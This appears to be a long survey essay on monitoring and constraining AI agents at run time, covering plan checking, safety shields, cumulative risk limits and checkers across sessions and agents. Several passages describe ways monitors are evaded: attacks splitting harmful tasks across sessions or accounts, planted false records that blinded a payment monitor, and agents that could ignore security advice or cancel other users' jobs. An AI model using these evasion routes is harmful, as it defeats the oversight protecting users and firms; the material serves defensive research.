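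Of the 14 existing models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall, finding 48.97% of the outstanding duties. No model got the list of duties exactly right in more than 10% of the runs that had any outstanding. Three guard models, which are trained to recognise unsafe content or actions, found at most 5.60% of the duties.

Duties were also harder to find when they had arisen earlier. Averaged over five models, recall was 42.82% when the earliest duty arose within the last four actions and 25.48% when more than 16 actions followed it. When five duties were outstanding at once, none of the models ever produced a complete and correct list.

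Feng and colleagues then trained a small model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic runs. It found 57.52% of the duties and listed them exactly in 21.67% of the runs that had any. It also reported a duty in about 11% of the runs that had none.

To see whether such lists help, they ran a coding agent on 186 SusVibes tasks and intervened when it first tried to finish. The agent received advice at most once and could then continue working.

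| Advice at the first attempt to finish | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| A reminder to recheck security | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| Duties listed by Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| Duties listed by ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

ObligationGuard's advice increased the number of secure solutions from 12 to 28. Of the 39 working but insecure solutions, 16 became secure, 20 stayed insecure and three stopped working. The agent did the missing work itself, so the gain depended on whether it could and would follow the advice. An agent trying to leave the code insecure could have ignored it.

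### Checking the plan first

A monitor has no information about the agent's later steps, but some agents write out a whole plan before they act. Schneider's theorem doesn't cover tools that analyse a program's text before it runs, because they have information about all its possible runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks duties by analysing the agent's plan before the agent acts.

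CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against malicious instructions hidden in emails and other data. In CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the interpreter starts. It translates the program into a finite-state machine whose states are points in the program, and records which tool the program calls at each point and which data come from untrusted sources. A model checker then tests each requirement against every path through the machine. If a requirement fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the planning model uses a description of that path to repair the program.

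One of the duties comes from a team that handles security alerts. Anyone who opens an incident ticket must later resolve it or escalate it:

AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ticket ∨ escalate ticket))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "sooner or later on every path". A program fails the check before any tool runs if it can open a ticket and then finish without resolving or escalating it. The repair adds the missing step to the program, which blocking actions cannot do.

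Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this setting, two of them duties, and altered a correct plan by hand to break each rule in turn. CaMeLoT caught all seven bad plans. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as they expected, because they had chosen mostly rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT also caught all four bad plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to prompts designed to produce them.

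In another test, a language model extracted requirements from user requests or written policies, and ordinary code turned them into formulas. In 20 prepared cases, checking plans against the formulas rejected every bad plan and accepted every correct one. These tests were small and used known violations, so they show that the method works on stated duties but not how often it would catch omissions in ordinary use.

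The check's accuracy is limited by its model of the program. CaMeLoT treats tool calls as black boxes, so a plan that calls the tool for resolving a ticket passes even if the call later returns an error. It also ignores branch conditions. Suppose a plan opens a ticket if an alert is serious and later resolves the ticket if the alert is serious. The checker includes a path on which the first condition holds and the second does not, so it rejects a correct plan.

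Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are available only at run time. Of 28 CaMeL policies for tools with side effects, CaMeLoT could check 22 fully in advance and left the rest wholly or partly to CaMeL. This split can also leave a duty undone even though the plan included it. CaMeL might allow the program to open a ticket and then block the later call that would have closed it.

The method also needs a plan that the agent will follow. CaMeL's interpreter executes the program that CaMeLoT has checked, but most agents in the loop described earlier choose each step after seeing the result of the last. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that has a plan but may depart from it. It proves that the required follow-up actions occur on every path to successful completion, blocks forbidden calls during the run, and checks for outstanding duties when the task ends.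 For example, one rule requires an agent to read back any file it has written. The proofs assume that the tools behave as described, and people must check the formal rules by hand.

On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plans reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10, partly because the agent could ignore its plan. The complete system, which also broke large plans into smaller verified ones, had none. Across 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues recorded no violations, but the agents still failed many of the tasks. On the 43 tasks that involved files, documents and terminal commands, the best of the four models completed 18.6% and failed the rest without breaking a rule.

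## Effects that arrive after the action

A filter has to decide whether to allow an action before anyone can observe its effects. Suppose the small firm has $25,000 in its account on Monday, and the bank will automatically pay out $20,000 in wages on Friday. The assistant proposes to pay a $10,000 invoice that isn't due until the following week. The manager has approved the invoice, so the payment breaks none of her rules. But it leaves only $15,000 in the account, so the wage payment fails on Friday.

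"The wages never bounce" is a safety property, because every violation has a bad prefix that ends on Friday. The filter can't control the bank, so it has to act on Monday. A suitable rule is easy to write. It would block any payment that would leave too little for the wages, and it needs only the proposed action and the current state, as long as the state includes the bank's scheduled payments. The manager lacked a model of consequences, which describes what can follow from each action in each state. Even with a model, a filter couldn't make the assistant pay the insurance premium.

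### Computing backwards from the harm

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to derive such rules automatically for software that learns by trial and error. Their method takes a safety requirement and a model of the environment, and treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment can respond in any way the model permits. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the harm forever, whatever the environment does. A shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region.

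The computation runs backwards. It starts with W₀, the set of all states in which the harm hasn't happened, and repeatedly removes any state from which every action might lead outside the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : ∃a ∀s′ ∈ Next(s, a): s′ ∈ Wₖ}

Next(s, a) is the set of states that could follow action a in state s. If the model has finitely many states, a round eventually removes no states, and those that remain form the winning region.

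In the wages example, the account is short after the Monday payment. Each day until Thursday, the assistant can remind a customer who owes the firm money, and the customer may or may not pay.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Pay the invoice | Short on Tuesday |
| Monday | Wait | Covered |
| Short on Tuesday | Remind the customer | Covered, or short on Wednesday |
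| Short on Tuesday | Do nothing | Short on Wednesday |
| Short on Wednesday | Remind the customer | Covered, or short on Thursday |
| Short on Wednesday | Do nothing | Short on Thursday |
| Short on Thursday | Remind the customer | Covered, or wages bounce |
| Short on Thursday | Do nothing | Wages bounce |
| Covered | Anything | Covered |

W₀ contains every state except "wages bounce". The first round removes "short on Thursday", because both actions available in that state might lead to the harm. The next two rounds remove "short on Wednesday" and then "short on Tuesday". The fourth removes nothing, since the assistant can wait on Monday. The Monday payment, three steps before the wages bounce, is the only action that leads out of the winning region.

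The result is a list of forbidden combinations of state and action. An ordinary rule filter can apply this list without predicting anything, because all the prediction was done when the list was made.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example, a hot water tank that must never reach 100 litres. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Opening it can therefore add six litres before anyone can close it, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

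The customer might well have paid by Friday, in which case the shield blocked a harmless payment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as the model allows, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, it could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The guarantee holds only while the real environment stays consistent with the model.

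### Allowing a small risk

Most useful actions have some chance of ending badly, so a shield that tolerates no risk may block nearly all of them. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore used probabilistic models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. For the arcade game Pac-Man, they estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. A verification program then calculated the risk of each move, defined as the probability that the player would eventually be caught after making it, even when playing as safely as possible from then on.

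The shield compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if δ times that action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Suppose each reminder has a 50% chance of getting the customer to pay. If the account is short on Tuesday and the assistant sends a reminder every day through Thursday, the wages bounce with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Skipping Tuesday's reminder raises the probability to 25%, which is twice the minimum, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. Doing nothing again raises the risk from 25% to 50% on Wednesday and from 50% to 100% on Thursday, so the shield allows both. The assistant can therefore do nothing for all three days without taking a forbidden action, even though the wages are then certain to bounce.

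The shield fails because it calculates each risk as if the agent will be careful from then on. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that shields of this kind don't guarantee any limit on the total risk. In one of its examples, an agent passes through three stages. It can take or avoid a 10% risk at each of the first two, and the third has an unavoidable 10% risk. The total is 10% if the agent avoids both optional risks, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. Under a limit of 20%, the agent can take only one optional risk, so a shield that applies the limit exactly has to remember whether the agent has already taken one.

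### How small risks add up

Suppose every step of a run independently carries a risk p. The agent gets through n steps without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Solving for p gives the strictest limit needed for a chosen total risk:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n), which is close to R/n when R is small.

| Steps in the run | Total risk at 0.1% per step | Per-step limit for a total risk of 1% |
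|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

A limit of R/n per step is strict enough even if the steps aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But it is hard to confirm that an agent meets this limit. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per step is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 independent steps without a failure. A total limit of 1% also applies only to a single run, so a firm with 1,000 runs a month at that limit should expect about ten harmful ones.

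Whoever sets the per-step limit must know the length of the run or cap it, because with any fixed p above zero the total risk approaches 100% as the run gets longer. Alternatively, the limit can shrink with each step. If step k may carry a risk of at most R/(k(k + 1)), the limits never add up to more than R. But if R is 1%, step 1,000 may carry a risk of only about one in 100 million. A history monitor can be more flexible by subtracting each action's estimated risk from a budget and refusing any further avoidable risk once the budget runs out.

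Even a monitor with a perfect model and a full memory can't enforce a limit on total risk without over-blocking. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a safe action or a fatal one. The limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action on only one side is therefore acceptable, but one that would choose it on both sides always causes the harm. When a run goes left and the agent proposes the fatal action, the monitor has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If it blocks the fatal action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable agent. If it blocks the action on neither side, an agent that would choose it on both exceeds the limit.

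The shield can be built on the assumption that the agent would have made the riskiest choices on the other side. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but Heck and colleagues found that such a shield allowed no more than a shield that tolerates no risk at all. Shields built from logs of past runs worked better in their experiments. Their method starts with the strictest shield and adds recorded choices one at a time, as long as the riskiest agent the shield would allow stays within the limit. The new permissions have to wait until the next run, because a shield that updated itself during a run could allow the fatal action on whichever side the run happened to take.

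### Actions that start other actions

A script, a scheduled job or a task delegated to another agent reaches the filter as a single call, but may later carry out hundreds of steps. Suppose the assistant schedules a nightly job that deletes everything older than 30 days from a temporary folder. When the filter checks the request on Monday, the folder contains only old drafts. On Thursday an employee moves last year's contracts into it, and that night the job deletes them.

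Running the scheduling command in a disposable layer, as Tether does, wouldn't reveal the problem, because at first the command only adds an entry to a schedule. It is better to send the job's own deletions through the filter as they occur, so the filter checks each one against the state at that time. A sandbox can serve the same purpose if it gives the job access only to files the firm can do without.

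Delegation is harder to check in advance. If the assistant asks another agent to tidy up the customer records, there is no code to inspect, and the steps depend on what the other agent finds. That agent therefore needs a filter too. Its steps also add to the total risk, so a run of ten actions that includes delegating a 500-step task should be counted as about 510 steps.

### Judging a program by its code

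If a program will run where the filter can't intercept its actions, the filter can judge it only by its code. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks how much a gatekeeper can learn from the code. The gatekeeper may read the program and run it for any length of time, but it must support each verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. The programs may use any computable procedure and run forever.

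Under the theorem, no rulebook can confirm every case of compliance with a rule of the form "never perform this action" without also approving an unsafe program. A rulebook can still confirm every violation, because the gatekeeper can run the program until it performs the forbidden action, and the number of steps then serves as the certificate.

To prove the second half, take any computation C and write a program that runs C and then performs the forbidden action if C finishes. This program is safe exactly when C never finishes. Suppose a rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. Anyone could then find out whether C finishes by running C while searching for a certificate, since one of the two must eventually succeed. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle also shows that for confidentiality rules, and for the duty to answer every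 request, no rulebook can confirm all violations or all cases of compliance.

For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, one can write a safe program that it fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Finding one would mean the rulebook had approved an unsafe program, so no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. Its code is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

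A time budget makes the question decidable. If programs may run for at most a million steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in a sandbox for that long and see whether it performs the forbidden action. No checker that is always right can be much faster in every case, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, which makes the prediction wrong if it arrives well before the budget runs out. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that ran the program for the whole budget classified it correctly.

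Among random programs, such difficulties are rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 32-step test missed 0.2% of the unsafe programs, and a 128-step test missed none. These figures leave out the programs whose behavior Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't determine. They are also a poor guide to what agents write, because random programs aren't designed to delay their effects, while agents' programs may be. For example, a job that archives accounts at the end of the year delays its main effect on purpose, and a short test would miss a mistake in it.

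One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds an exception. It is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The example has the same asymmetry as the theorem. As The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* points out, a finite search would be enough to show that the conjecture is false.

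A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify this program, but the theorem would still hold because every rulebook misses infinitely many other safe programs. A similar program could search for exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved in November 2026 in code that software can check step by step.

In practice, a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle notes that a checkable list is enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux kernel works this way, admitting only extension programs that it can prove safe. The small firm could do the same by allowing the assistant to schedule jobs only from a few templates, such as "copy this folder every night". The drawback is over-blocking, which matters little if the templates cover most of what the firm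 needs.

### Whether anyone can build the model

An engineer can write an adequate model of a water tank or a bank account in an afternoon. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the approach to advanced AI systems with three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under that model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a strict proof. But the world model has to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution.

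Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

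Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that someone using a world model must still show that it matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, would rather put that effort into working out directly what could go wrong. Other researchers have proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

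Defenders of guaranteed safety answer that a model can be sound without being exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, they say, it would be enough to check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. They acknowledge that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it is another case of over-blocking. It also covers only one way a sequence could be dangerous, and someone has to establish that the list of ways is complete.

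The defenders consider the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots or for anything that depends on how individual people will react. Critics reply that this limit weakens the case for urgency, because that case rests on powerful systems acting in open settings.

Part of the disagreement in 2024 was about whether anyone could produce the necessary proofs with a reasonable amount of work. AI can now do much of that work, and Claude supplied key steps of the Riemann hypothesis proof. But according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Lean, the program that checks such proofs, confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis,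 they can compare one line of mathematics with a definition that has been stable for over a century. No such agreed definition exists for a world model of a hospital or a laboratory, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still stands.

The defenders' remaining answer is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple backup controller if the observations depart from the model. This works if the backup can still recover from the agent's current state, but late effects make that hard to guarantee. Suppose the firm has $35,000 on Monday, enough for both the invoice and the wages, but its model leaves out a $6,000 tax payment that the bank takes on Wednesday. The shield allows the invoice payment on Monday. On Wednesday the monitor detects a lower balance than the model predicted, but the firm is now $1,000 short for Friday's wages and can't take the invoice payment back.

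## Harmful combinations of allowed actions

In the wages example, a single payment caused the harm. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, and a filter that judges them one at a time allows them all. Another checker's ability to catch the combination depends mainly on which records it receives.

| Where the actions take place | Example with the assistant | Records the checker needs |
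|---|---|---|
| In one run | It pays a $6,200 invoice as two payments of $3,100 | The earlier steps of that run |
| In several sessions, accounts or agents | It pays one half for one employee on Monday and the other half for a colleague on Tuesday | The runs of everyone who can pay the invoice |
| Among many users | Thousands of firms' assistants empty their accounts at one bank on the same morning | The actions of firms that have nothing to do with each other |

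If one log contained all the relevant actions in chronological order, each of these requirements would be a safety property of that log, and a monitor that received the log and controlled the payments could enforce the requirement. But such a log may not exist, or whoever holds it may be unable to act on it.

### Steps within one run

The manager's third rule blocks any payment above $5,000 without her approval. Suppose the printer accepts instalments and the assistant pays $3,100 twice. Neither payment is above the limit, so the filter allows both. A history monitor can add them up instead, and allow a payment of x on invoice i only if

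approved(i) or paid(i) + x ≤ 5,000,

where paid(i) is the amount the assistant has already paid on that invoice during the run. It then allows the first instalment and blocks the second.

A filter that remembers past actions can fully prevent this problem if someone writes a rule about totals and decides what to add up. A limit on the total per invoice misses an order that the printer bills on two invoices, while a limit on the total per supplier could block a long series of small, unrelated bills. The rule may also need to track something other than money. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that manages a mobile network and repeatedly lowers the priority of public-safety traffic. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a required recovery time.

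In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on total disclosure with a live agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B. The agent handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible by itself, but the user had consented to only a limited amount overall. The researchers ran the task 60 times with each of three guards.

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
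|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Tracks the total disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 is well within chance, so checking each action's purpose had no measurable effect. This finding is more informative than the perfect score of the guard that tracked the total, because that guard counts the same quantity that the test scores. Pandey and colleagues themselves treat its score as confirmation that it works as designed. It also blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any guard, so how often the problem occurs depends on the model. Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six guards and judged that only two track enough to enforce a cumulative limit.

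Working out where data went is harder than adding up amounts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. Like Tether, the paper's monitor tracks where data goes, and it compares the result with the user's restriction.

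The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of those steps, it caught 16. When Hossain and colleagues restored the record but removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. The record was therefore of limited use without that comparison. When the complete monitor gated one of their two agents, malicious runs that did damage fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100.

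These results assume a complete record. If part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown", and the gate blocks the action. With deliberately incomplete logs, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations, and the agent completed 76.7% of its harmless tasks instead of 83.3%.

People can still approve many unsafe requests when they see the history of a run. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the run. A screen that showed the combined effect of the steps lowered the rate to 24.2%, but the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance.

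Some violations can't be detected even from the whole run. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes tool calls that are reasonable given everything in the conversation but break a rule because of a fact stored elsewhere. Suppose the assistant emails a draft contract to a colleague who left the project yesterday, and only the personnel records show the change. A longer memory of the run would not help the checker. It needs access to the personnel records, and with that access even a rule filter could block the email.

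### Replaying recorded attacks

A few general rules about an agent's action history might catch many attacks without anyone tailoring them to each application. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on existing logs using MonPoly, a program that checks a log of events against formulas about time and data. Most of the logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the agent's inputs may contain hostile instructions, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks made up of tool calls that look harmless individually.

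Their five general rules all require an approval before a risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. The rule for deletions is

□ ∀a (delete(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "at every point in the run" and ◆ means "at this point or an earlier one". The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%, which is too many for a gate that blocks actions automatically.

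These figures provide little evidence about the value of memory, because the logs contained almost no relevant history. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an approval, and only six of the STAC attacks did. If approvals never appear, "no payment without an earlier approval" means the same as "no payment", and Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The logs also had no timestamps or session identifiers, so nobody could use them to test a daily limit or a total across several sessions.

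In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later, so better record-keeping would not have been enough. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose policies require agents to ask for confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything. However, τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a rule about approvals would catch.

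AgentDojo does record whom the user has paid before. On its banking tasks, the general rule about payments flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flags a payment only if the recipient is absent from the earlier account data, flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but the effect was similar across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, where the narrower rule raised 75 fewer false alarms.

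The narrower rule also depends on the history being genuine. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a false record of the recipient in the agent's inputs, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by treating a recipient as known only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. The revised rule resisted the planted records and still caught as many attacks, but it would fail if an attacker controlled the account system.

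### Steps spread over sessions, accounts and agents

Suppose one employee asks the assistant on Monday to pay half of the printer's invoice, and a colleague asks it on Tuesday to pay the rest. A history monitor starts each run with an empty record, so it finds only one payment of $3,100 each time. Recording more of either run would not help. A record of payments shared by both sessions would solve the problem, and the firm's ledger may already be one. But if the second half arrives as a bill from the printer's sister company, the checker also has to link the two bills.

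A person with bad intentions can likewise split a task so that no part looks harmful. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a checker gains by pooling a user's sessions. A detector that checked each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks in their test. Magnet, which tracks which components of known harms each user has obtained, caught 75.0%, and nearly all of its alarms were still correct. Experts must list these components in advance, so Magnet can miss a harm nobody has described. It also pools activity by user account, and Isak and Dressman did not test attackers who use several accounts.

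Even with every session on file, the checker has to find the relevant ones. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* as a search problem that comes before any judgement about harm. Requests that serve the same hidden purpose may share no words or subject, so an ordinary search for similar text tends to return the wrong ones. The researchers trained a small search model to match requests by purpose instead.

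The parts may also be spread over several agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, using 119 scenarios in which an organisation's data was divided among agents so that no single agent held anything sensitive. A questioner then tried to combine the agents' answers, sometimes to learn a private fact and sometimes for a harmless purpose. The agents knew which combinations were sensitive, and the researchers varied how the agents decided whether to answer. Each cell below gives the share of private facts protected, followed by the share of harmless questions answered.

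| Model | Own history, one decision | Own history, several votes | Shared history, all agents vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% / 64.4% | 97.1% / 57.4% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% / 64.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In both voting methods, a single vote to refuse was enough to block an answer. GPT-5 protected most of the private facts without any shared history. The questioner needs every part, so one agent can prevent the leak by recognising its own part and withholding it. For the two weaker models, repeated voting provided most of the protection, and sharing histories mainly let the agents answer more harmless questions. An agent that sees only its own history can therefore sometimes prevent a leak, but it has to refuse more often because it can't tell whether the other parts have already been revealed.

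### Totals across many users

Suppose 4,000 small firms use the same assistant, and each keeps $25,000 at the same regional bank. One morning a report suggests the bank is in trouble. Every assistant proposes to move its firm's money elsewhere, and every owner approves. The requests come to $100 million, but the bank can pay out only $80 million that day, so it fails. A monitor with a complete record of one firm's assistant would find only a sensible, approved transfer.

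The bank can see the total, and perhaps the company that provides the assistant can too. But the total doesn't determine which transfers to refuse, because all 4,000 requests are alike and each firm has a good reason to want its money. Whoever holds the shared record also needs a way to divide the $80 million and the authority to enforce the division.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a smaller version of this problem in which users' agents competed for a shared resource. Their 77 scenarios covered researchers with a common computing budget, programmers waiting to merge code before a release, patients booking at a full clinic, and groups placing a single order or booking. In each scenario, they compared one agent serving every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages.

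The teams produced worse group outcomes than the single agent in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent. In the merging task, the teams achieved 81% and the single agent 92%. For group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

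In one of the computing scenarios, four users had 92 jobs that needed a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Each job was legitimate, but the agents had to give some up. Paliskara and colleagues found that low scores in larger teams coincided with money spent on jobs that never finished and with agents that did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. A filter might limit the wasted spending, but it would not limit the idleness.

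Rules that protect each user separately could make the group worse off. A manager would probably want a rule against cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and the runs in which it happened usually achieved more than other runs of the same scenario, although this doesn't prove that the interference was the cause.

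Some simple remedies worked well. Teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent after a lead agent was added with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked the final purchase while the purchasing agent had unread messages from the others. When they repeated runs that had previously failed, 73.1% of those with Opus 5 honoured the user's request with the block, compared with 45.5% without it. This block is an ordinary rule filter, since it needs only the proposed purchase and the current number of unread messages. It helps because the missing information had already been sent to the agent.

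The experiments involved at most a few dozen agents and measured lost value, not disasters, so they are weak evidence about thousands of firms and a bank. But they show that a group can do badly even when no agent is at fault by the standards of its own task.

Total counts of agents' actions may also be the wrong thing to monitor. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose where to send requests for a set of eight jobs. Before choosing, the agents in a group received either the same numbers or different ones. With Gemini, the agents chose option A 142 times out of 216 when the numbers were the same and 144 times when they differed. But only one of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs when the numbers were the same, compared with 13 when they differed. A checker that counted choices of A across all the groups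 would find almost no difference between the two cases. To detect the difference in completed jobs, it would also need a record of which agents were in the same group.

### Counters, quotas and shared logs

Most of this is arguably ordinary bookkeeping. Banks already limit daily withdrawals, online services limit requests per account, and the decidable rules that Ray describes include spending caps. Agents also seem to accept such limits. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a system that enforces rules about the order and number of tool calls, agents repeated a blocked call after a warning less than 1.1% of the time. The warnings added about six tool calls with one model and ten with another.

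The reply is right about many cases, especially when the harmful quantity is a number somebody can name in advance. Its drawbacks depend on how much information the checkers share. If they share none, each user needs a fixed quota small enough to keep the total safe even if everybody uses it in full. With a safe total T and N users, the quota is T/N, which for the bank is $80 million divided by 4,000, or $20,000 per firm per day. On a normal day, 50 firms might each want to move $25,000. The quota blocks all 50 transfers, although together they come to $1.25 million, which is 1/64 of the safe total. The quota also fails if a firm can get a second one by opening another account.

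A shared counter would allow all 50 transfers. On the bad morning it would allow 3,200 and refuse the other 800. But every transfer would have to wait for the counter, which must count requests, not just completed transfers, as in the Dogwood example. If the counter breaks down, its operator has to either stop all transfers or lose the protection. Serving firms in order of arrival also rewards the fastest assistants, so a firm that knows about the limit has a reason to withdraw its money at the first rumour.

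The checks also differ in how much private information they require. The bank's counter needs only amounts, but a checker that recognises the parts of a divided task needs the content of people's requests, perhaps over months, and somebody has to decide who may read them and when to delete them. If the parts went through different companies, those companies would have to share customer records with each other. Lotfi and colleagues note that activity logs and identifiers for agents are neither standard nor compulsory, and that existing methods of enforcing rules over time cover only single agents.

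Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses, because it is harder to get many of these than many user names. Such links can also connect unrelated people. For example, 50 people in an office may share one internet address, and a limit per address would then count their separate, harmless requests as one user's.

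## Requirements that compare one run with another

A monitor could catch most of the combinations described so far if one log held all the relevant actions. But no log is enough to check the rule that the assistant's emails to outsiders must not depend on anybody's salary. Suppose the assistant comes across the staff designer's salary in an unlabeled budget sheet and then offers a freelance designer $40 an hour. The offer is ordinary, and it breaks the rule only if the assistant would have offered a different rate had the salary been different. Nothing in the run shows whether it would have.

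Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named such requirements hyperproperties. They treat a system as the set T of all the runs it can produce. An ordinary requirement is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system meets it if T ⊆ P, so a checker can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, and the system meets it if T ∈ H, so whether a run is acceptable can depend on which other runs are possible.

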